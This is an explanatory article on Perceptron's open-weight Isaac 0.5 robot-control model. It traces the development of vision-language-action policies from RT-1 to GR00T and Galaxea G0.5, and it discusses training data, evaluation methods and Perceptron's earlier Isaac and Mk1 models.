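# Isaac 0.5: Perceptron's open-weight model for industrial robots

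## What Isaac 0.5 is and what a robot model does

Isaac 0.5 is an artificial-intelligence model for controlling robots, mainly in warehouses and factories. Perceptron, a company founded by two former Meta researchers, announced it on 26 August 2026. The model is a single neural network with 36 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of input passes through only part of the network. It takes in images, video, written instructions, the robot's joint readings and the robot's recent movements, and it produces text, positions in an image, estimates of a task's progress, or robot movements.

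Perceptron describes two uses for Isaac in its model card, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face. A team can fine-tune Isaac (train it further) on the team's own demonstrations until it controls a robot directly. Or the team can feed Isaac's answers about what the cameras show into its existing control software.

Isaac is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, though the training data may not be public. Perceptron chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The planned release also includes training code and manifests, which are inventories of the data and files, but the card does not list the videos and robot recordings as part of the release. Perceptron's Isaac is unrelated to NVIDIA's Isaac, a platform of models, simulation tools and runtime libraries for robot developers.

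### Why most factory robots repeat themselves

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2025, after factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. Most of them work without anything like Isaac. The federation uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". For most of these machines, "reprogrammable" means that a person can teach the arm a different routine.

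Operators usually teach the robot with a teach pendant, a hand-held control device. According to AMT, a US trade association for manufacturing technology, the operator uses the pendant to drive the arm to a position, stores that position, and goes on to the next. In production, the arm revisits the stored positions. A welding robot taught this way doesn't have to recognize a car door, because a fixture holds each door in the same place.

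This works very well as long as the item and the surroundings stay the same. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, tells its inspectors that a robot's motion is predictable under those conditions, and that a change in either can affect what the robot does. A new product therefore requires new programming, and AMT says the method's main drawback is that the robot has to stop work in the meantime. That downtime matters little in a plant that makes one part for five years, but a warehouse cannot run on stored positions alone, because the next parcel may be a shoebox or a bag of dog food.

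A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. A learned policy calculates those movements instead of relying on stored positions. Engineers train a neural network on many recordings of tasks until it produces suitable movements for scenes that differ from the recorded ones. If the shoebox lies ten centimetres further left, the camera image changes and the policy adjusts the movement, without anyone having to use the pendant.

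A learned policy can make a robot arm less predictable, and predictability is what makes ordinary industrial robots manageable. A worker near a programmed arm can learn its cycle, although OSHA notes that even these programs contain rare movements that surprise people. An arm under a learned policy may take a slightly different path every time. OSHA says artificial intelligence lets robots adjust to what their sensors detect, but warns that such advances can bring new hazards.

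### Sorting packages

Akshat Shrivastava, one of Perceptron's founders, uses package sorting to explain what a model like Isaac has to do. To sort a pile, the robot must read a label, locate the boxes, choose one and plan what order to move them in.

Reading the label and locating the boxes are perception, which means turning pixels into facts about the scene. The useful output is text for a label, such as a postcode, and a position for a box. Isaac gives positions in normalised coordinates, which are scaled to the image's width and height instead of counted in pixels. A box centred two-fifths of the way across the image keeps the same horizontal coordinate if a higher-resolution camera with the same view replaces the original.

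Choosing a box and planning the order are reasoning tasks. The image alone doesn't show that the small carton has to come off before the crate underneath it, or that parcels for the noon van go first. To work that out, the model has to combine the positions it has found with its instruction and some knowledge of how piles behave. It also has to work with incomplete evidence, because a camera gives a fair idea of a parcel's size, a much poorer idea of its weight, and no information about a box buried under three others.

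Control begins when the arm first moves. It reaches for the chosen box, turns the gripper to match the box's sides, closes the gripper, lifts the box, carries it and lets go. Then perception starts again, because the model must detect whether the box is still in the gripper and how the pile has changed.

These stages overlap more than their names suggest. Choosing a box depends partly on control, because the robot has to pick one its gripper can hold. A soft plastic mailer may be the obvious next item but slip out of two rigid fingers. Engineers have often built picking systems as a chain, in which one network outlines the packages, a separate program ranks the possible picks, and another computes the arm's path. They can test and replace each part without touching the others, but details can be lost between parts. If the first program passes on only an outline, a later one cannot recover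 the sag in the plastic that would have ruled out the grasp. Perceptron is betting that one network, trained on all the stages together, will keep such details available until the robot moves.

Timing is the difficult part of that bet. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the computing industry, says planning can tolerate the delay of a wireless trip to a data centre and back, but the action layer can't, because it runs at hundreds of cycles a second. A robot can take a second to decide which box comes next, but if it pauses that long with its gripper half closed, it could drop the box. A large model that does both jobs has to be thorough enough for planning and quick enough for action.

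### One arm, from image to movement

A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including its joints, gripper and cameras. For example, an arm beside a conveyor might have six rotary joints, a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and another overhead. Replacing the fingers with a suction cup changes the embodiment, and the command "close" no longer means anything. Even with the same gripper, commands do not transfer neatly between arms, because turning the shoulder joint by five degrees moves the hand of a long arm further than that of a short one.

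This is why robot data has always been harder to pool than text. Text from different websites can be used together, but a list of joint angles from one machine is nearly meaningless on a machine with different joints. Perceptron trained Isaac on recordings from more than 35 robot systems. That variety should help the model distinguish what all grasping has in common from what is specific to one gripper, though a factory with an unusual arm would still expect to collect some demonstrations of its own.

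Isaac is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model that already handles images and text. To follow the instruction "put the dented carton aside", a policy trained only on robot recordings would need demonstrations with dented cartons. A VLA can draw on what its underlying model learned about dents and cartons from pictures and captions, so it needs robot recordings mainly to learn how to move them aside.

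What the policy hands to the arm is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted in one go. Written as a formula,

(a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}) = π(o_{≤t}, instruction)

where π is the policy, o_{≤t} stands for everything the robot has sensed up to time t, each a is the command for one instant, and H is the number of instants in the chunk. For the arm at the conveyor, one command could be seven numbers: a target angle for each of the six joints and a width for the gripper. Suppose the arm takes 50 commands a second and each chunk covers half a second. The policy then produces 25 commands, or 175 numbers, at a time. (These are round figures for illustration, not Isaac's settings.)

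Chunks are useful because large networks are slow compared with motors. They give the model half a second to run, instead of the fiftieth of a second it would have if it ran for each command. Longer chunks give the model more time, but the arm also spends longer following predictions made from an old image. If the box slides after the camera takes that image, the remaining commands in the chunk still aim at where the box used to be.

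### Four kinds of training data

Text models were trained on material that people had already put online, but robot developers have no comparable supply. According to *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the internet has no free data on robot actions, so the company has to create its own. Perceptron addresses the shortage by mixing four data sources, which differ mainly in how much information they contain about the commands a robot needs.

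General video, meaning ordinary footage of people and things, is the cheapest kind of data and by far the most plentiful. Perceptron values it for the range of objects, activities and places it shows. A model can learn from it that stacked boxes topple when someone pulls out the bottom one, or that tape has to come off before a lid opens. But the footage contains no robot commands, the camera is often too far away to show people's fingers, and video doesn't record how hard they squeeze.

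Egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, puts the hands in the middle of the frame. It shows the approach to an object and the moment of contact, which a gripper has to imitate. Software can estimate the path of the wrist and fingers from this footage, which brings it closer to a record of movement. But the movement is that of a human hand, with five fingers and a sense of touch, while the arm at the conveyor has two fingers and perhaps no sense of touch. People do not film enough of this material on their own, so a market for it has developed. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, another start-up of former Meta researchers, which launched a platform for gig workers who film themselves doing physical work. The company says three frontier AI labs are among its customers.

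UMI data comes from a person using a Universal Manipulation Interface, a hand-held gripper with a camera attached, which narrows the gap between human hand and robot gripper. As the person picks items off a shelf, for example, the device records the view from the gripper, its path through space and how far its jaws open. If a robot has similar jaws and a similar wrist camera, the recording shows nearly what the robot's own camera would have shown. No robot has to be present, so one person can record in a kitchen and a stockroom on the same day. However, the recording doesn't account for the rest of the robot's arm. A human arm moved the gripper along that path, and a robot bolted to the floor may be unable to reach the same spot at the same angle, or to get there as fast.

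Teleoperation data has no such gap. A person steers the actual robot through the task, by joystick or by moving a matching pair of arms, while the system stores the camera images, the joint positions and every command. Each image is paired with the command that followed it, in the robot's own units. Perceptron says teleoperation grounds the model's other learning in a specific embodiment. These recordings lack variety because they show only places where robots stand and tasks that someone thought to set up.

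Teleoperation hours are also the most expensive in the mix, and their cost per hour does not fall much with scale. A thousand people with phones can film a thousand hours of video in an hour, but recording that much teleoperation in the same time would take a thousand robots, each with a trained operator and a workspace. Operators tend to work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands, so an hour of recording holds fewer completed tasks. Someone also has to put the boxes back between attempts, and recording stops when the gripper breaks.

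### Predicting a recording and moving a robot

Developers use teleoperation recordings to both train and test a policy. They keep some recordings out of training, show the model the images from them, and compare the movements it predicts with those the operator made. The average error is called the held-out action loss. It takes little computation, gives the same result every time, and lets developers compare hundreds of versions of a model without running a robot.

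In a closed-loop test the model drives a real or simulated robot and receives the results of its own movements, so its errors can accumulate. Suppose each chunk from the policy moves the conveyor arm two millimetres too far to the left. On a recording the error stays at two millimetres, because the next image comes from the operator's run, in which the arm was in the right place. On a live robot the next image shows an arm that is already off course. A policy that has learned to correct itself will steer back, but otherwise the arm may be two centimetres off after ten chunks, with the gripper closing on the edge of the box, in a position that no operator recorded.

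A model can also have a high held-out action loss and still complete the task. If the operator in the recording went around an obstacle on the left and the model goes around it on the right, both routes deliver the box, but the loss counts the model's route as a large error. A low loss is therefore a good sign, but a poor substitute for counting how many boxes end up in the correct bin.

Counting boxes requires a robot, a workspace and somebody to reset the scene, the same expenses as teleoperation. Simulation avoids much of that expense, and simulators are getting better at modeling delicate contact, which they used to handle poorly. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using NVIDIA's tools to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. Researchers still need to confirm simulated successes on hardware. Perceptron bases its main claim for Isaac, that general video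 can replace most teleoperation, on held-out action loss.

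## Robot control models from 2022 to mid-2026

Robot policies like Isaac grew out of RT-1, which Google researchers published in December 2022. Over 17 months, the researchers made about 130,000 recordings of 13 robots while people steered them through more than 700 tasks. RT-1 carried out instructions from its training set in 97% of attempts and new instructions, which recombined skills and objects from the recordings, in 76%. Objects that were not in the recordings were a harder problem, and 13 robots could not record every object.

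RT-2, which Google presented in 2023, got that missing knowledge from the web. The researchers took a vision-language model trained on web images and text and trained it further on robot recordings. They wrote movements as text by dividing the range of each command, such as how far the gripper moves sideways, into 256 steps and using the step's number as a word. The model could then predict a movement the same way it predicted the next word of a caption. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1.

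The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and produced only one to three commands a second. Writing movements as words also gets slower as robots get more capable, because the number of words grows with the number of joints and commands per second, according to the Galaxea Team's *Galaxea G0.5 Technical Report* (2026). An arm that takes seven numbers per command and 50 commands a second would need 350 of these words every second, which the model has to produce one after another.

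### Pooling recordings from many robots

In 2023, researchers from 21 institutions combined their data in Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Two open-weight policies followed in 2024. One of them, Octo, was a small network with at most 93 million parameters. It was trained on about 800,000 of those recordings and was not built on a vision-language model. Its developers tested it on nine robot platforms and intended it as a starting point that other laboratories could fine-tune for their own arms and sensors.

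OpenVLA used RT-2's approach, training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on 970,000 recordings. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X's, the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 that Google had trained on pooled data. RT-2-X was closed, but a laboratory could download OpenVLA and run it on one good graphics card.

The pooled recordings still came from different robot bodies, and NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes them as an "archipelago" of data islands. OpenVLA also generated one command at a time, as RT-2 did. At 50 commands a second, each command is almost the same as the one before it, so most of the model's computation goes into repetition.

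### π0 and π0.5

Physical Intelligence addressed the speed problem with π0, published in October 2024. It trained the model on about 10,000 hours of its own robot recordings, covering 68 tasks on seven robot setups, and on pooled data from other laboratories. In π0, a vision-language model reads the camera images and the instruction, and a much smaller set of parameters, called the action expert, produces the movements. The action expert uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a whole action chunk in a few steps, so the model doesn't have to write out movements word by word. This made π0 fast enough to send 50 commands a second and to do jobs such as folding laundry. Many later policies copied this two-part design.

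Developers still tested most of these models in rooms that closely matched the training recordings. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to clean homes it had never seen. The team used robots with two arms, a lift and a wheeled base, and recorded about 400 hours of them doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources: fixed arms in other homes, laboratory robots, the Open X-Embodiment dataset, and web images with captions, questions or marked objects.

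π0.5 works in two steps. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", it first writes the next subtask, perhaps "pick up the plate", and then produces an action chunk for that subtask. As a formula,

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, ℓ)

where ℓ is the instruction, o is what the robot senses, s is the subtask and a is the action chunk. The movement depends on the subtask but not directly on the instruction. This lets the two steps learn from different material. A fixed arm in a laboratory can teach the model how to pick up a plate even though that arm has never cleaned a kitchen, while labelled images can help it work out that the plate comes next.

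For the main test, the team had the robots work in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten attempts per task in each home. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report consistent success, but they give the scores for each home only in a chart, and the scores include partial credit. The drawer task gives one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer, so a robot that picks up a spoon and opens the drawer scores 50% without putting anything away. The team also saw odd failures, such as a robot that kept opening and closing the same drawer.

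The team then tested how the number of training homes affected performance. It trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, gave each version the same number of distinct samples, and tested them all in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a version trained on recordings from the test homes themselves. This result depended on the rest of the data mixture. Models trained only on recordings from the 104 locations, or only on those from the test homes, did much worse.

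Removing recordings of other robots from π0.5's training data made the model clearly worse at the household tasks. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to the overall score, but the model chose subtasks less well and had more trouble picking out kinds of objects that its robot recordings lacked. The experiment showed that recordings from other robots can replace most recordings from the target robot. It did not test general video, because the web data consisted of images with text. Perceptron's claim for Isaac concerns general video and so goes much further than this result.

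### GR00T and pseudo-actions

In March 2025, NVIDIA released GR00T N1, an open-weight model for humanoid robots that has 2.2 billion parameters and was trained partly on video that had no robot commands attached. Its developers arranged the training data as a pyramid, with web data and human video at the wide base, synthetic recordings in the middle, and recordings from real robots at the narrow top. NVIDIA's own teleoperation data totaled just 88 hours.

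Human video has no commands for a policy to imitate, so NVIDIA made substitutes. It trained a network on pairs of frames taken a short time apart in the same video. One half of the network compresses each pair into a short code, and the other half reconstructs the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The reconstruction is accurate only if the code describes what changed. When NVIDIA compared frame pairs with similar codes, it found robots and people making the same movement, such as swinging the right arm to the left. The policy then learned to predict these codes, called latent actions, as though they were commands for another robot.

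For the middle of the pyramid, NVIDIA fine-tuned video generators on its 88 hours of teleoperation and used them to produce 827 hours of new robot footage, in which the robot might pick up a different object or put it somewhere else. Another network, trained on real robot recordings that pair images with commands, then estimated the commands that would produce the movements in the generated footage. These estimated commands are called pseudo-actions. In 11 hours, NVIDIA also produced 780,000 recordings in simulation, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations.

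A weakness of latent actions is that they encode whatever changed between two frames, which in egocentric video includes every turn of the wearer's head. A policy can learn a good deal from them about how scenes change without learning which motor to turn.

An update three months later gave some indication of how much the video helped. NVIDIA's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025) describes a model that also learns to predict a compact summary of how the scene will look shortly afterwards, so it can learn from human video even when the commands are missing. NVIDIA tested it on picking up and placing ten objects absent from its original training. GR00T N1 never succeeded, and N1.5 succeeded in 15% of attempts. After further training that included first-person videos of people handling those objects, N1.5 reached 55%.

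NVIDIA also taught N1.5 eight new actions, using 50 generated recordings of each instead of teleoperated ones. The robot succeeded in 90% of attempts at pressing a button, 55% each at pouring water, hitting a keyboard and unrolling a mat, 45% at using a vacuum cleaner and 40% at watering flowers. Its success rate was 20% for lighting a candle and 15% for moving a computer mouse around. The average was about 47%, which is impressive for skills learned from synthetic footage but far too low for a production line.

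### The turn to human data and video in 2026

The BeingBeyond Team's *Being-H0.5* (January 2026) increased the amount of human data in the training mixture. The team gathered more than 35,000 hours of material: 16,000 of egocentric human video, 14,000 of robot recordings from 30 embodiments, and 5,000 of general images and text. It treated the human hand as another robot. Each kind of movement, such as the position of a wrist, has its own slot in a shared list of commands, and people and robots fill the slots that apply to them. A single set of trained parameters controlled five quite different robots. It also had some success on tasks for which the robot being used had supplied no data, though the team describes that success rate only as "non-zero".

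The BeingBeyond Team moved away from robot data less than one might think from the total, because it added the human videos to a large robot dataset. The 14,000 hours of robot recordings are more than Physical Intelligence collected for π0. The human videos also came with estimates of how the hands moved, so they were closer to UMI data than to ordinary footage.

In July 2026, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) described LingBot-Video, a model from the robotics company Robbyant that generates video from text and images. It relies more on ordinary video. The team trained it on a large collection of internet video, plus more than 70,000 hours of footage of robots at work, navigation and first-person activity. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token (a small piece of the input) uses eight of 128 specialised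 sub-networks, plus a shared one. A version with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any token, came close to the training loss of a conventional network with 14 billion and ran 2.6 times as fast on very long videos.

This is a good argument for the design, since robots need large models that run quickly, but it is weaker evidence about control. LingBot-Video scored 0.620 on RBench, ahead of the best closed model in the comparison at 0.607, but RBench evaluates only generated videos of robots. Ma and colleagues also built a version that takes a robot's commands and generates the video that should result. That could be useful for simulation, but a policy has to generate commands from video.

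An overlapping team at Robbyant took on that reverse problem in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Web video is abundant, they write, but ordinary training on it does not teach a model how actions change the world. Their model, LingBot-VA 2.0, predicts a compressed version of the next frames and the latent action that links them to the current ones, so unlabelled web video can supply training examples in much the same form as robot recordings. The team fine-tuned the model on four real tasks, with 20 teleoperated demonstrations each, and reported better overall results than π0.5. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, LingBot-VA 2.0 succeeded in 93.6% of attempts, compared with 79.8% for π0.5.

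Two other scores on the same benchmark make it less clear that video explains that gap. The first LingBot-VA, which adapted an existing video generator with robot data and lacked the new pretraining, had already reached 92.2%. Galaxea's G0.5, which was trained mainly on robot recordings and questions about images and does not generate video, reached 93.3%. All three models had also trained on 27,500 demonstrations from the simulator, which may have left little for the pretraining to contribute.

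The effect is even harder to isolate in LingBot-VA 2.0, because its training data included thousands of hours of robot demonstrations and thousands of hours of egocentric video with labelled hand positions. To find out what unlabelled video contributes, a team would have to hold the robot data fixed, vary only the video, and count completed tasks on a real robot. NVIDIA's test with ten new objects came fairly close to this, but its videos showed people handling those same objects. By mid-2026 it was clear that such targeted footage could help a robot, but it was still unclear how much a random hour of web video helps.

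### Whether one network can both see and act

The Galaxea Team objects to the two-part design that π0 made popular, in which the vision-language model only prepares a summary for a separate action expert that produces the movements. The model's language abilities, such as reasoning in steps or responding to a small change in wording, affect the robot only if the summary preserves their results.

The team's best evidence concerns forgetting. Training an action expert sends corrections back into the vision-language model that damage what it already knew about images and language. A common remedy is to block these corrections and train the vision-language model to predict actions as tokens instead. The Galaxea Team argues that anyone who uses this remedy already accepts that predicting tokens is what protects the model, so they might as well control the robot that way too.

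G0.5 is a single network with about 2 billion parameters that outputs its reasoning and movements in one stream, much as RT-2 did. To avoid RT-2's slowness, it compresses each action chunk into a few groups of codes, one group for each part of the robot's body, and leaves out the parts that do not need to move. The team compared it with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's model, after fine-tuning all three on the same data for the same length of time. Across six combinations of task and robot, with 15 attempts each, G0.5 succeeded 76.7% of the time, π0.5 53.3% and N1.7 24.4%. Their scores on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, were 98.9%, 96.9% and 97.0%, too close together to predict those differences.

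The real-robot gap is large, but the action expert may not explain it. The models also started from different vision-language models and used different training data, and Galaxea ran the tests on its own robots, which it counts as familiar to G0.5. Most of G0.5's lead came from folding towels and cartons. In the task closest to warehouse work, moving five boxes to another table and stacking them, π0.5 scored 93.3% and G0.5 scored 80.0%.

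A separate test on another company's arm, without fine-tuning on that setup, exposed a problem with G0.5's perception. When the robot had to put a towel into a white, semi-transparent drawer, G0.5 at first succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 90% for π0.5. After the team stuck orange cards inside the drawer, G0.5 rose to 100%. With the cards in place, G0.5 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts across the whole test and π0.5 in 57.5%. Warehouses contain a lot of clear plastic, and marking all of it this way would be impractical.

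NVIDIA's experience is also evidence against using a single network. For N1.5, it froze the vision-language model completely, so that robot training could not change it, and simplified the connection between its vision and language parts. In a test where a humanoid had to put one of two fruits on a plate, the robot went for the correct fruit in 93.3% of attempts, up from 46.6% with N1. NVIDIA credits these changes with much of the improvement in following instructions, although it had also improved the vision-language model itself. Another team got better results with the opposite approach, making the vision-language model do the controlling. Even the Galaxea Team kept an optional flow-matching module for robots that need to respond faster than a stream of tokens allows.

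## Perceptron's work before Isaac 0.5

Before founding Perceptron, Armen Aghajanyan and Akshat Shrivastava worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where they trained single networks on mixtures of text, images and other material. Much of Isaac 0.5's design comes from that work.

### Scaling laws for mixed data

When one network learns from two kinds of data, the two can help each other or compete for the same parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for a formula to predict which will happen. They ran more than 250 experiments with networks of 8 million to 30 billion parameters and seven kinds of data: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, computer code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They converted all the data into tokens so that one network could learn to predict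 any of it.

For a single kind of data, they fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss (the average prediction error), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the network and the dataset become. The exponents α and β determine how quickly a larger network and more data reduce the rest. For code, β was 0.32, so ten times as much data cuts the last term by about half. For images, β was 0.13, and the same increase cuts it by only about a quarter. Learning from pictures therefore takes a great deal of data.

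For two kinds of data, i and j, in equal amounts, the formula becomes

L(N, D_i, D_j) = ½[L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] − C_ij + A_ij/N^α_ij + B_ij/(D_i + D_j)^β_ij

The first part is the average loss of two networks, each trained on one kind of data. C_ij is the most that combining the two kinds can reduce the loss, and the last two terms are the loss added by competition between them. Those two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. Once their sum falls below C_ij, one network trained on both kinds does better than two separate ones.

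The formula predicted that speech and text would stop competing at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a network with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate speech and text networks. The prediction was impressive because the team had fitted the formula to networks with at most 6.7 billion parameters. But this tested only one pair, and the seven kinds of data included neither video nor robot commands.

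The team also found that a network can go for long periods without improving on part of its training mixture. In one run, a 2.7-billion-parameter network trained on speech and text made no progress on speech for roughly 15,000 steps. Larger networks had fewer of these pauses, which supports using a large model for a mixture as varied as Isaac's.

Perceptron later used the same method to estimate how much teleoperation data general video can replace. This question is narrower because only the model's error on robot movements matters to a factory, not how well it predicts video.

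### Chameleon and MoMa

Many models that handle both text and images process each with a separate component and then combine the results. Chameleon, which Meta researchers published in May 2024, put text and images into one sequence from the start, an approach called early fusion. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) explains that Chameleon's tokenizer converted each image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, chosen from 8,192 visual codes. These codes belonged to the same vocabulary as the pieces of words, so the network could predict text and image tokens in the same way and produce a picture partway through a passage of text.

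Meta trained Chameleon on about 10 trillion tokens. It did better than Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V at writing long answers that mix text and images.

Isaac 0.5 also uses one sequence, but Perceptron has added time, the robot's state and its previous actions to the text and images. The instruction, the label on a parcel and the angle of the robot's elbow can therefore influence one another inside the network, rather than being combined only at the end. Unlike Chameleon, Isaac does not generate images, because a robot does not need them as output.

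Early fusion uses many tokens. At 1,024 tokens per image, four images, or two seconds of video at two frames per second, fill the 4,096-token sequence that Lin and colleagues used in their experiments and leave no room for text.

In the summer of 2024, Shrivastava and Aghajanyan developed MoMa with colleagues at Meta to try to reduce the computation needed for training. MoMa is a version of Chameleon with a mixture-of-experts design in which text tokens go only to text experts and image tokens only to image experts. Within each group, a learned router assigns tokens to experts. Text and image tokens share the attention layers, where they exchange information.

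With four text experts and four image experts, MoMa reached the same training loss as a conventional network with 3.7 times less computation overall, 2.6 times less for text and 5.2 times less for images. A network with eight experts open to both kinds of token used 3 times less overall, 3 times less for text and 2.8 times less for images. Separating the experts thus helped a lot with images and slightly hurt text. In a speed test on smaller networks, the separated design also processed 17% fewer tokens per second during training than a conventional network that needed the same computation per token.

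Results on new material were less favorable to the separation. Lin and colleagues measured perplexity, a form of prediction error for which lower is better. MoMa did better at predicting an image from its caption, scoring 392.5 on a standard set of photographs, compared with 426.5 for the network with shared experts. The network with shared experts did better at predicting a caption from its image, which is much closer to what a robot model has to do. It scored 18.9, compared with 20.9 for MoMa.

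Isaac 0.5 keeps MoMa's mixture of experts but doesn't separate the experts by kind of data, so every token has access to the same pool of 256. The caption results favour that choice, although Perceptron may also have inherited the design from the Qwen-family network on which it based Isaac.

The MoMa team also tried to save computation with mixture-of-depths, which lets tokens skip some layers of the network. In every second layer, a router let through only the 25% of tokens with the highest scores. This raised the overall saving to 4.2-fold in training, but the method failed when the network had to generate output. During training, the router could compare all the tokens in a batch, including later ones. During use, the later tokens don't exist yet, so a second router had to predict which tokens the first would have chosen. In a test on a smaller version, random errors in just over 0.5%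 of the routing eliminated the advantage. A token that wrongly skips a layer gets no processing there, whereas one sent to the wrong expert still gets some.

The null route in Isaac 0.5 is a milder form of skipping, because a token sent to none of the 256 experts still passes through another expert that is always active. This should make routing mistakes less harmful.

### From Meta to Isaac 0.1 and 0.2

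Aghajanyan left Meta after nearly six years to start Perceptron with Shrivastava. The company, based in Bellevue, Washington, dates its founding to November 2024, but the technology news site VentureBeat found a state filing from 9 October that already listed both men. Aghajanyan became chief executive and Shrivastava chief technology officer.

Perceptron released its first model, Isaac 0.1, in September 2025. It was very small for its time. Perceptron gives its size as 2 billion parameters, while *Isaac-0.1 FiftyOne Model Zoo Integration* (Sahota, 2025), a guide to running the model in a tool for managing image datasets, lists 2.57 billion.

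Perceptron's *Isaac-0.1-Base*, the model card for the version before the final stage of training, lists two pretrained parts: Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, and SigLIP2, an image encoder from Google. An image encoder converts each patch of a picture into a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. This design departed from Chameleon's. In their paper on MoMa, Shrivastava, Aghajanyan and their colleagues had warned that joining separate encoders can limit how well a model combines text and images. Perceptron probably used pretrained parts anyway because they saved the start-up the cost of training on 10 trillion tokens.

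Isaac 0.1 could point to what it described in an image. If a user asked what was broken in a machine, it could answer in words and mark the damaged region. Perceptron says this reduces invented answers and lets people check the model's reasoning, since a user can see whether the marked region contains a crack. Robots also need a vision model that can point, because even a correct description such as "the box near the door" isn't precise enough to position a gripper.

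The model could also learn to recognize a new defect from a few examples in the prompt. A manufacturer might include three photographs with the scratches marked, then ask the model to find the scratches in a fourth. The model's parameters stay the same, so the manufacturer doesn't need to collect a large dataset and train a special detector. But the examples have to accompany every request, and they must fit within the model's limit of 16,384 tokens along with the new image and the question.

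Perceptron said Isaac 0.1 matched or exceeded models more than 50 times its size, which would mean models with over 100 billion parameters. It published two charts of results, one for questions about images and one for locating objects, but did not name the larger models in the accompanying text. The claim is more plausible for locating objects than for general knowledge, because many large models had little training in giving coordinates.

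Perceptron released Isaac 0.2 in December 2025 as a preview with 2 billion parameters, and also released a version with 1 billion. According to Perceptron's *Isaac-0.2-1B*, the new models could write out short reasoning steps before answering, which helped with small objects and ambiguous scenes. They were also better at reading distorted text, using desktop software and producing output in a fixed format that other programs can process.

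Isaac 0.2 also had a tool called Focus, which let the model request an enlarged crop of part of an image when a detail, such as a serial number, was too small to read. This makes fine detail legible without processing the whole image at high resolution, but each crop requires another run of the model, and a robot has to wait for it.

Perceptron made a more modest claim about size for Isaac 0.2, saying that it outperformed systems ten times larger on visual tasks. The company designed it to begin answering in under 200 milliseconds, fast enough for many uses on a factory floor. In 200 milliseconds, a robot arm that takes 50 commands a second would receive ten. Perceptron released the parameters of both generations of Isaac for download under a non-commercial licence.

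### Mk1

On 12 May 2026, Perceptron released Mk1 ("Mark One"), a closed model that customers can use only over the internet. It handles video as well as still images and can follow an object while it is hidden behind something else. When a user asks when something happened, the model returns the start and end times. In one of Perceptron's examples, it determines whether a basketball player shot before the buzzer by checking the position of the ball against the shot clock.

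Mk1 costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. VentureBeat puts this at 80–90% below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a Perceptron chart that combines input and output prices, Mk1 costs about $0.30 per million tokens, GPT-5 about $2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about $3. The input price matters most to a warehouse, because it sends the model hours of camera footage and gets back perhaps a few lines of text.

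The company reported these benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Task | Mk1 | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatialBench | Judging where things are in indoor scenes | 85.1 | Qwen3.5-27B: about 84.5; Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5: 78.4 |
| RefSpatialBench | Finding the place that a phrase describes | 72.4 | GPT-5m: 9.0; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2.2 |
| EgoSchema, hard subset | Answering questions about first-person video | 41.4 | Qwen3.5-27B: 41.4; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 25.0 |
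| VSI-Bench | Spatial reasoning over video | 88.5 | All rivals in the comparison scored lower |

The large lead on RefSpatialBench mostly reflects how bad general-purpose models were at pointing. Mk1 barely beat Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on one test and matched it on another. The EgoSchema score is also low in absolute terms. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20% right, and the hard subset contains questions that can't be answered from the first and last frames alone. A robot faces the same kind of problem when it has to notice what went wrong halfway through a task.

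Mk1's score on VSI-Bench is more impressive. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reported 68.8% for SenseNova-SI, a family of models trained on eight million examples chosen to teach spatial skills. But VSI-Bench contains only indoor scenes, as Wang (2025) points out in *SITE towards Spatial Intelligence Thorough Evaluation*. EmbSpatialBench is also limited to indoor scenes, and its 3,600 questions follow fixed templates, according to *OmniSpatial* (2025). Neither benchmark tests whether a model can pick up objects.

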